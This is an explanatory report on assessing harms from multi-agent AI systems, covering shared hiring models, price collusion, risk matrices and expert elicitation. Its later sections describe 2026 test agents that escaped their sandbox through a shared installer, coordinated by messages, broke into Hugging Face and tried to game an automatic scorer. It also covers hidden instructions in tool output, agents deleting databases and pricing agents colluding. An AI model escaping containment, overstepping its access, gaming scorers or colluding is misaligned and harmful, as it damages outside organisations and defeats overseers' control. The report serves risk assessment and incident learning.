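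The researchers then had 20 LLMs score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the scores to simulate a job market. All employers had the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same LLM, 75% would get none, since all the employers would interview the same people. These percentages include applicants who were unsuitable, so they are not rates of wrongful rejection.

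A second simulation was more favourable to shared models. It had 60 applicants and 30 employers with one vacancy each, and an employer whose first choice took another job could hire someone else. Applicants who found a job tended to get one they liked better when all the employers used the same LLM, because the most popular applicants could choose between several offers. But sharing an LLM reduced the benefit of applying to more employers. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

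*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a group of decision-makers, such as employers, can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them alone. This can happen without any sudden shock. In the simulated job market, employers that all used one randomly chosen LLM hired fewer of the best applicants. However, employers did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' mistakes were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

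Switching to another kind of AI may not remove the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and specialised decision models made correlated errors when grading work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models, did not examine hiring, and could not separate possible causes such as similar training and disagreement among the human graders.

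In practice, employers may not each choose their own model. Bommasani and colleagues report that about 700 companies were using one supplier of hiring software, HireVue, in 2021. They contrast this with human recruiters, citing a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Someone rejected by a biased recruiter had a reasonable chance of meeting a fairer one at the next company. If most employers buy the same software, that chance could disappear.

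### When agents react to each other's prices

In a market, agents can harm the public while doing what their owners want. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical online marketplace where several sellers tell their agents to maximise profit. Each agent learns from experience that its competitors match any price cut, which shrinks everyone's margin, and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level. Because the agents never exchange messages, a search of their communications would find no evidence of coordination.

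There is evidence of this from real markets, though not with LLMs. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Suppose a station earns 10 cents a litre and sells 5 million litres a year (both numbers are invented). A 36% increase is worth $180,000 a year to the station if sales stay the same, while a driver who buys 1,000 litres pays $36 more. Someone assessing harm to the organisation would find a gain, and someone assessing harm to individuals would probably dismiss $36 as trivial, so the harm is obvious only to someone who adds up what all the customers lose.

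Agents can also destabilise a market by reacting to the same signal. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an energy company cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price in response to the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent gets its user a good deal at the time, but the suppliers can't plan how much energy to buy.

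| Market harm | Evidence cited by Reid and colleagues | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prices above the competitive level | German petrol stations with pricing algorithms | Observed, without LLMs |
| Prices above the competitive level | LLM agents setting prices | Simulated |
| Sudden crash | The 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion of US share value | Observed, without LLMs; algorithmic trading was one contributor |
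| Exhaustion of a shared resource | LLM agents managing fisheries and pastures in the GovSim tests, where most runs quickly used up the resource | Simulated |
| Mass switching between suppliers | Customers' agents chasing the lowest price | Hypothetical |

The observed cases show that automated systems can cause these harms, and the simulations show that LLM agents can behave in similar ways. Neither gives the probability that LLM agents will do so in a particular market. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had warned about the general problem of many firms relying on the same few models.

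### Shared tools and the loss of trust

Agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but a fault can also spread without a break-in. Reid and colleagues describe a public server that offers agents a tool, such as a translation service. If an attacker adds hidden instructions to the tool's output, every agent that uses the tool may follow them or pass them on in a summary. Organisations that have never dealt with each other can then have the same failure on the same day, even if they tested their own agents carefully.

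An assessor can at least list the outside services an agent depends on and ask what would happen if each one failed or gave wrong answers for a day. For the hiring panel, the result might be a short delay. For agents that manage electricity grids in several cities, it could be simultaneous blackouts. These can cause a greater total loss than the same blackouts at separate times, because there may be too few engineers to deal with them all at once.

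Loss of trust is harder to measure because it can affect people who never used the system that failed. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. If one person can appear as dozens of independent reviewers, readers have less reason to trust honest reviews too. A company considering agents that post reviews should count this loss of trust as a possible harm, even if every review it posts is accurate.

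### Comparing harms with the EU Code and other schemes

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers some help in comparing such different harms. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can voluntarily follow it to comply with part of the AI Act, according to *AI Act Documents*. The code isn't written for employers that only use such models, but they can borrow its questions.

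The Code takes its definition of "systemic risk" from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. That impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is narrower than harm to society in general. It excludes the harm that the petrol stations' algorithms did to customers across many towns, because those algorithms weren't advanced general-purpose models.

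Appendix 1 of the Code also considers characteristics of a risk's impact, such as its speed and reach, whether it cascades, and whether anyone can reverse it. An assessor could apply these to the cases above as follows:

| Characteristic | Employers share a model | Pricing agents collude | Customers' agents switch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Grows as more employers adopt the model | Develops over many price changes | Could take minutes |
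| Reach | Everyone looking for work in that field | Every customer in the market | Customers and suppliers |
| Cascading | Months without work create another gap for the model to penalise | Competitors follow each price rise | Each price change triggers more switching |
| Irreversibility | A later interview can't restore lost years | Refunds are possible, but the fair price is hard to establish | A supplier may go bankrupt before prices settle |

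The table is more informative than a single severity score because it helps readers choose different responses for different harms. Fast harms need to be slowed or stopped automatically, since people would react too late. Slow harms leave time for a yearly check, but may never become dramatic enough for anyone to investigate.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also differ between fast and slow harms. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model shared by several employers led to unlawful discrimination, the 15-day deadline would probably apply, but it would start only when the provider became aware that its model was involved.

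The Cooperative AI Foundation's division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion is more useful for finding the mechanism behind a harm. The petrol stations' high prices look like collusion. Agents that exhaust a fishery are in conflict, since each tries to maximise its own catch. Two companies' agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but interpret "deadline" differently. These categories help in choosing a remedy, because better communication would help with the misunderstood deadline but could make collusion easier.

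However, the three employers' panels don't fit any of these categories. They never interact, and the harm comes from their acting alike. An assessor who uses the scheme should add a question about which other organisations are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Who is in a position to see the harm

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that applies to all the interacting agents. The tier affects who can gather the evidence for an assessment.

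| Tier | What it means | Who can see harm across organisations | What one deployer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | Nobody, unless a supplier or regulator compares deployments | Test its own system as a whole and vary the models it uses |
| Federated governance | Several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace | The marketplace or another shared body, if members give it data | Share incidents, join joint tests and ask for market-wide monitoring |
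| Open environments | Agents meet strangers' agents with no common authority | Nobody has a complete view | Limit what its agents can do, treat other agents as untrusted and help to develop shared standards |

An organisation can easily place itself in the wrong tier. The invented employer controls all four agents on its panel, which suggests singular governance. But if applicants use their own agents to write and submit applications, the panel also interacts with agents the employer doesn't control.

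In a marketplace, the operator is better placed than any seller to detect collusion. It can look for matching price rises among sellers that are supposed to be independent, and suspend trading if the rises pass a limit. It can also impose a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which would slow mass switching. A single seller could review its agent's reasoning for signs of collusion, but would lose money by correcting the price if its competitors didn't. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that the marketplace make such checks compulsory.

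The three employers have no marketplace operator. A supplier that sold the same panel to all of them could count the people whom every panel rejects, if its contracts and data protection law allowed it. A regulator could require this count. Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 already require audits of hiring algorithms, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that there has been little analysis of several firms using the same algorithm.

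### Is the estimate too speculative to use?

A risk manager at the invented employer could object that none of this helps with a decision about one panel. The estimate of people shut out by all three employers runs from 2 to 900. The employer doesn't know which models its competitors use and can't control their choice. Much of the evidence about LLM agents in markets comes from simulations. With so much uncertainty, an assessor could choose assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

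The objection is correct for some harms. Reid and colleagues leave diffuse effects out of their analysis, such as people losing influence over their lives as organisations gradually replace human judgement with agents, even when each step is reasonable. An employer cannot sensibly calculate how much its panel contributes to that loss, nor could one customer's agent estimate how much it contributed to a market crash. The assessor should describe such harms in words instead of inventing numbers.

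The objection is much weaker for shared models, because the employer can compare its options without knowing exactly how bad the problem is. Suppose all three employers use the same panel and wrongly reject the same 900 people. If one of them switches to an equally accurate model whose mistakes about suitable applicants are independent, it will still make 900 wrongful rejections. But it will reject only 18% of the 900 people the other two wrongly reject, so the number rejected by all three will fall to 162. If the new model repeats half of the old model's mistakes, the number will fall only to 450. An assessment based only on the employer's own error rate would show no benefit from switching.

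The employer can also test how much the panel's mistakes overlap with another model's. In the employer's 400 test files, the panel wrongly rejected 12 of the 100 suitable applicants. If the other model also wrongly rejects 12 of them, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1.4 people. An overlap of 8 would mean that the models have much the same weaknesses and that switching would help less than the employer hoped. The test would take little extra work, since the files already exist.

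The alternative model might make more mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects 6% of applicants instead of 4.5%, with independent mistakes. Switching would then reduce the number shut out by all three employers to 216, but this employer would wrongly reject 300 more people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose every chance than to lose one, which is a value judgement. Before anyone makes that judgement, the assessor should ask the supplier how many employers in the same field use its panel. If the supplier won't say, the assessment should include both figures, 900 and 162, with the assumption behind each.

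## Rating the risks and deciding what is acceptable

The invented employer now has an expected loss for itself, a rate of wrongful rejection for each group of applicants, and a range for the number of people whom three employers all turn away. Its managers still have to compare these with each other and with the benefits of the panel. A single score for each risk would make this quick but hide details that affect the decision, such as whether the harm happens overnight or over several years. The assessor should therefore describe each risk in writing before anyone scores it.

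### A profile for each risk

Reid and colleagues suggest four sets of questions about impact in their 2025 report:

- Scale and reach: does the harm stay within a small group, or can it spread to a large population?
- Velocity: how quickly could the harm appear and get worse?
- Persistence and reversibility: is the harm temporary and easy to remedy, or difficult or impossible to reverse?
- Cascading effects: could the failure set off other risks?

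Their example is the hypothetical shop whose agents split orders to avoid an approval limit. They give it a high likelihood of persistent and cascading disruption, with large financial losses, and add that empty shelves could damage the shop's reputation among many customers. The profile leaves out velocity, which the shop would need to decide how often to check.

The register below applies the questions to the two invented panels. The figures for both the hiring panel and the marketing panel include a safety factor of two.

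| Who bears the harm (invented) | Harm and estimate for one year | Scale and reach | Velocity | Persistence and reversibility | Cascading effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | $370,000 in expected legal losses, including a 2% chance of a $5 million action | One company | Claims arrive months after the rejections | Money can settle a claim, but good candidates have gone elsewhere | One successful claim may encourage others |
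| Applicants | 900 suitable people lose an interview and about 110 of them a job | 630 of the 900 have had a career break | The email goes out the same day | Reversible until someone else has the job | A longer gap in employment may lead to more rejections |
| Labour market | Three employers all wrongly reject the same 2 to 900 people | Could include everyone in the field if more employers buy the panel | Grows over months or years | A later job can't restore lost years | People may leave the field or stop applying |
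| Consulting firm and its clients (marketing panel) | 3 weak drafts, before the manager's check | One client for each plan | Weeks pass before launch | Reversible until the client spends the money | A client may leave |

As the velocity column shows, an applicant loses the interview on the day of the email, but the employer may not receive the first claim for months. If the employer waited for claims before investigating, it would have harmed hundreds of people by then.

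The rows also differ in how much evidence supports them. The applicants' row depends on a guess about the safety factor and on 12 failures in a test of 400 applications. The labour market row depends on which models other employers use, which nobody at this employer knows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does not claim to cover diffuse risks that build up over time, and gives labour market disruption as its example. The assessor should note next to each estimate how confident they are in it.

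### Risk matrices and priority numbers

Many organisations would next put these risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown as green, amber or red. A very simple matrix for financial losses might look like this:

| Chance in one year | $100,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million, up to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High |
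| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium |

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects that very unequal risks can share a cell. On this matrix, an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 90% chance of losing $9 million are both "high", but the second has an expected loss of $8.1 million, about 67 times the first's $121,000.

Cox also shows that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the invented employer has an 11% chance of a data breach costing $1.1 million, and a 90% chance of having to repeat a recruitment round at a cost of $900,000. The matrix rates the breach "high" and the repeated round "medium", but the repeated round has an expected loss of $810,000, nearly seven times that of the breach. An employer with money to deal with only one would choose the breach if it relied on the matrix.

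Such reversals are most likely when the more probable risks are the less severe ones. Cox finds that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. This is worrying for multi-agent systems, where minor errors are probably much more common than disasters.

Another problem with the risk priority numbers in FMEA is that they are calculated by multiplying scores that only indicate an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In the invented FMEA of the hiring panel, an email to the wrong address has a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 40. Raising the severity to 10, because a violent former partner might read the email, only brings the number to 80. That is still lower than the 144 for an agent that writes a wrong comment, which by itself harms nobody.

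Even the choice of labels can change the ranking. Suppose one risk scores 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and another scores 3 and 4. Their products are 10 and 12, so the second risk ranks higher. If the assessor relabels the severity levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same but the products become 32 and 16. The first risk now ranks higher, although neither risk has changed.

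The best defence of matrices is that they help people talk about risk. A recruiter and an engineer can fill one in together in an afternoon without any statistics. If one rates wrongful rejection "unlikely" and the other "certain", they may discover that one meant a single application and the other a whole year. They might never have had that conversation over a spreadsheet of probability distributions. A matrix seems fine for this purpose, as long as its bands have numbers and people return to the register to decide which risk to deal with first.

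### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is by working through the events that would have to happen. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook that guides assessors through it:

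1. The assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm could follow if it were as advanced as is plausible for that system.
2. They write scenarios that connect the system to a harm step by step, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
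3. They give the harm in each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
4. They estimate the likelihood of that harm within a set period, using nine bands that each cover a tenfold range or more.
5. The workbook looks up the two levels in a matrix and returns a risk level from 0 to 9.

To calculate the likelihood, assessors estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. The estimate of 900 wrongful rejections follows this method. Multiplying the probabilities that an agent makes a confident mistake (0.1), that the others adopt it (0.3) and that the recruiter misses it (0.75) gives 2.25% of applications, or 450 people. The safety factor doubles this to 900.

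The likelihood bands suit the panel less well. The panel is almost certain to reject someone wrongly within a year, so one wrongful rejection and 900 would both go in the top band. The assessor would have to distinguish them by severity, on a scale that also has to cover global catastrophes.

The workbook uses a matrix, so it has some of the weaknesses that Cox describes. Wisakanto and colleagues defend broad bands as a way to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. They also require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, so readers can challenge individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use this as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembles the scenario.

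When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the workbook keeps the highest estimate that someone can still justify. For each group of items, it also reports the highest risk level of any scenario. Using the highest values keeps an average from hiding a serious risk, but it makes the result depend on who takes part, because a larger team is more likely to include someone with an unusually high estimate. The highest risk level also doesn't show how many scenarios reached it, so readers need the accompanying count of scenarios.

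Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on expert judgement and may not be perfectly reproducible. They describe the workbook as an early version in initial user testing. For now, its scenarios and written reasons are probably more useful than its risk levels.

### Asking experts for missing numbers

If there is no record of how often something happens, an assessor can ask several experts for estimates and combine them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it on a large company's systems. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without an LLM.

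The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success, assuming that task was the hardest their LLM could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with the others, then revised it. The researchers averaged the revised estimates.

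The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the LLMs available at the time, and at 40% to 65% with an LLM that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth task, one group's final estimates were between 55% and 60%, while both estimates in the other were 33%. The group with the higher estimates thought that an LLM able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The group with the lower estimates thought that real malware development was too messy for the puzzles to reveal much. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, and recommend studies that measure more directly how much an LLM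 helps people with the real task.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* extends the approach from one step to a whole scenario. Researchers choose the scenarios, build a model of each, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each part of the model would change at different scores, and combine the answers by simulation. The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, because mixing values from different experts could produce combinations that no expert believes.

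Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, AI systems available during the study raised the estimated risk. But the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

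The method can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single scenario, so nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers asked an LLM to answer as several different cybersecurity specialists. In the scenario that both the human experts and the LLM estimated, the LLM predicted a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty. The simulated specialists all come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

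The invented employer could use a much smaller version to check its 2% chance of a $5 million legal action. Suppose five employment lawyers estimate 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 9%. The average is 3%, which raises the total expected loss from $370,000 to $420,000. The median is 2%, which leaves the total unchanged. Before choosing between the average and the median, the assessor should find out why one lawyer said 9%. If that lawyer knows of a similar case against a competitor, the other four may want to change their estimates.

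### Whose risk appetite counts

Senior managers normally set an organisation's risk appetite. This makes sense for the employer's row of the register, because the company bears the consequences if they get it wrong. For the applicants' row, the same managers would be accepting a risk on behalf of 20,000 people who can't remove them, while the company keeps the savings.

The managers aren't neutral, though they could reasonably reply that somebody has to decide, that applicants have no organisation to speak for them, and that the panel may reject fewer suitable people than recruiters did. The employer could ask a carers' organisation and staff representatives to help set the limit on wrongful rejections, and publish the limit. No single employer can sensibly set a limit for the labour market row, so that decision belongs with a regulator or legislature.

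Trading a harm for a benefit is easier to justify if the same people get both, have agreed to the arrangement and can receive compensation. A client of the consulting firm signs a contract, pays less for its plan and can ask for a refund, but a rejected applicant has no such agreement, benefit or remedy.

One rule for such trades is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Suppose a second recruiter could reread the hiring panel's rejections for $200,000 a year and prevent another 300 wrongful ones. At $411 each, this would save the employer about $123,000 in expected legal losses, so the check wouldn't pay for itself. But those 300 interviews would lead to about 37 jobs, at a cost of roughly $5,300 each. If the applicants' losses are counted too, it is hard to argue that the check costs far more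 than it is worth.

### When a limit overrides the calculation

An expected-value calculation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It can favour caution, since even a very small chance of a global catastrophe can outweigh a large benefit. But it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them.

Suppose an update to the hiring panel would reduce wrongful rejections from 270 to 70 among applicants without a career break, but increase them from 630 to 680 among those with one. The total would fall from 900 to 750, so the update would be an improvement if every wrongful rejection counted equally. But if many of the career breaks were due to disability or caring for children, the employer might be breaking discrimination law. An employer can sometimes defend a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage by showing that the job requires it, but making fewer mistakes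 about other applicants wouldn't show that.

Some legal limits do not allow this kind of defence. The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, however much an employer would gain. An organisation can also set its own absolute limits, based on people's rights, for harms such as death or serious injury.

The employer should therefore check the legal limits first, then the limits it has set for each group of people, and only then weigh the remaining risks against the panel's benefits. If it began with the benefits, managers might decide that a large enough saving justified a possible legal violation.

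### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the decision

Priya and Tom are two invented assessors who accept every number in the table below. The table is based on the assumption that the employer's recruiters, working without the panel, wrongly rejected 5% of applicants in each group.

| Wrongful rejections a year (invented) | Recruiters alone | Panel with a recruiter's check | Recruiters handle career breaks, panel handles the rest |
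|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 applicants with a career break | 200 | 630 | 200 |
| 16,000 applicants without a career break | 800 | 270 | 270 |
| All 20,000 applicants | 1,000 | 900 | 470 |

Priya would approve the panel with the recruiter's check because it wrongly rejects 100 fewer people than the recruiters do, and she considers each lost interview equally bad. Tom would refuse because 430 more people with career breaks would lose an interview so that others could do better. Neither has made a mistake, and testing another thousand applications wouldn't settle their disagreement.

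The two groups of cybersecurity experts, by contrast, disagreed about what the puzzles predict, and better evidence could resolve that disagreement. Assessors can find out which kind of disagreement they have by asking each other what result would change their minds. If Tom said he would approve the panel once a larger test showed equal rates for both groups, the employer would know what to improve.

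Priya and Tom could both support the arrangement in the last column, where recruiters read all the applications with a career break. But if the managers had agreed in advance that no group's rate could be more than twice the overall rate, they would have to reject it, because the rate for applicants with a career break would be 5%, slightly more than twice the overall 2.35%. Using recruiters alone would pass that test, even though it would wrongly reject more than twice as many people as the arrangement in the last column.

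A better rule might be that no group should do worse than it did under the recruiters. ISO 31000 lets an organisation amend its criteria as it learns more. Since the managers would be changing the rule after seeing the results, they should record the old rule, the new one and why they switched.

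## Checking the assessment against incidents

The estimates in the hiring panel's register are predictions, and an assessor can check some of them against incidents elsewhere. This was difficult in July 2025, when Reid and colleagues listed "limited precedent" among the challenges of governing multi-agent systems and relied mostly on hypothetical cases. By November 2026, assessors had several real incidents to learn from. In the most serious incident that OpenAI has identified involving its own models, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems.

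### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software, and they misused it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

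METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

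Investigators disagree about the purpose of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own report, which describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Keeping solutions off shared platforms would help prevent a repeat only if the agents were after solutions. METR's evidence is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

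None of Gradient's six failure modes from 2025 describes the incident well. Conformity bias explains part of it, since OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. Collusion, from the Cooperative AI Foundation's list, fits better. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues mention groups of agents that take over shared infrastructure or gain collective abilities nobody authorised. An assessor using the 2025 checklist should add this possibility.

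### Established and possible harms

The table below separates effects the companies have confirmed from harms that could have followed or that nobody has yet established. It draws on OpenAI's technical report (2026), which describes the effects on other services, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Who | Established effects | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer and deployer | An outage of the shared software service, an intrusion into a research cluster, and delayed training runs | Penalties, if California wins a lawsuit over the incident |
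| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories; the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials | Lost customers |
| Other organisations | Agents used four accounts on four other services and took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Costs to the account holders, which none of these accounts gives |
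| Individuals | Agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed | Misuse of private data belonging to users or employees |
| Society | No measured harm | Damage to everyone who downloads a model, if agents had altered it |

The Modal customer's application may involve one of the four accounts, so an assessor shouldn't add them together as five victims.

The worst harm to society remained only a possibility, as Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. This is a much smaller loss of privacy than a break-in at the platform might suggest.

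None of these accounts gives the total cost. One partial figure is METR's estimate that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. An assessor who estimates only the cost of repairs could therefore leave out a large investigation expense.

### What an assessment of the deployer would have missed

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the functioning and availability of its products. An assessment that covered only OpenAI would therefore include the outage and the delayed training, but leave out Hugging Face's repairs, the Modal customer's application and the users whose credentials the agents found.

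A deployment record written before the test could easily have looked reassuring. It would have listed no outsiders as exposed, because sandbox tests are supposed to take place before outsiders are at risk. It might also have described the agents as separate systems, even though they shared the software service. Permission to install software would probably have seemed as harmless as the hiring panel's permission to change one database field.

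Hugging Face didn't run the agents that attacked it, so even a perfect assessment of its own agents would not have covered them. An organisation that runs no agents may still need an entry in its risk assessment for agents run by others.

During its response, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An assessor who lists an AI tool as a recovery control should check that it will work on the material a real incident would produce.

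### An incident with only one agent

The deletion of PocketOS's databases in April 2026 is a more ordinary business failure. The published accounts mention only one agent, so the incident isn't an interaction failure by *EAIR*'s test and provides no evidence about how often conformity bias or miscommunication occurs.

A single-agent incident like this is still useful for estimating harm, because a group of agents with the same access could have deleted the same databases, and the car rental businesses would have lost the same records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, includes a similar case in which one coding agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files and their version history. An assessor who marked file deletion as reversible because old versions exist should check whether an agent could delete those versions too.

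Early reports can be wrong about how many agents took part. On 25 July, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) still attributed the attack on Hugging Face to one autonomous agent. An assessor should look for a technical account before classifying an incident as single-agent or multi-agent.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database groups news stories and company statements about the same event into one record. Its record of the attack on Hugging Face, *Incident 1604*, includes 12 reports. It lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, but not the Modal customer, even though one of the reports is about that customer. The record displays no severity rating.

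The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects and classifies incidents automatically from the news. It has at least nine entries that cover the same attack, and they classify it differently:

- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, lists economic or property harm and reputational harm.
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from the next day, lists the same types but justifies them as disruption of critical infrastructure.
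- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, adds harm to human or fundamental rights without explaining which rights.

All three entries list businesses as the only affected group. Two have a severity field, but it contains only "AI incident", a label that distinguishes actual harm from a hazard but doesn't indicate how bad the harm was. An assessor could use the harm types to look for gaps in a register, but would have to judge severity from the original accounts.

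### Why the counts give no failure rate

Counting records would give one attack on Hugging Face in the first database and nine in the second. Record counts can also understate the number of events. A single record in the AI Incident Database covers 53 reported instances of OpenAI's agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside websites.

Reporting is also selective. IBTimes UK reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 incidents were not all successful attacks. If the figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents at a company under intense scrutiny. The 900 wrongful rejections in the hypothetical hiring example might never appear in any database, because neither the applicants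 nor journalists would know about them.

Even a complete list would not reveal how many systems ran without trouble. The number of records depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of systems × share that have an incident × share of incidents recorded

If a database contains ten incidents involving hiring panels in one year, the true incident rate could be high or low. If employers ran 2,000 panels and the database recorded 5% of incidents, there were 200 incidents and 10% of panels had one. If employers ran 20,000 panels and the database recorded half, there were 20 incidents and only 0.1% of panels had one. For the same reason, twice as many records next year could mean worse agents, more agents or more attentive journalists.

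The figures for the attack on Hugging Face are unusually good, but they don't provide a general rate either. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were no more than 3.5% of them. An employer can't use 3.5% as the chance that its own agents will attack someone, because the agents in these tests had reduced safeguards and often impossible tasks. They also influenced each other, so the 700 could reasonably count as a single failure.

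### Recording near misses and interceptions

An organisation can learn more about frequency from its own near misses, which are failures that could have harmed someone but didn't. OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the shared software service, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

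Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. To judge how seriously to take an alert, an organisation also needs to know how many similar alerts led to nothing.

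OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A near-miss record should therefore go to someone who can stop the system, and should cover:

- what the agents did, and which versions were running
- whether a check stopped the failure or it was luck
- who could have been harmed, including outsiders
- when the failure began, when someone noticed and when it stopped
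- who made the decision to continue or stop

Detection and stopping are worth recording separately. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September but that the training run continued for two more hours.

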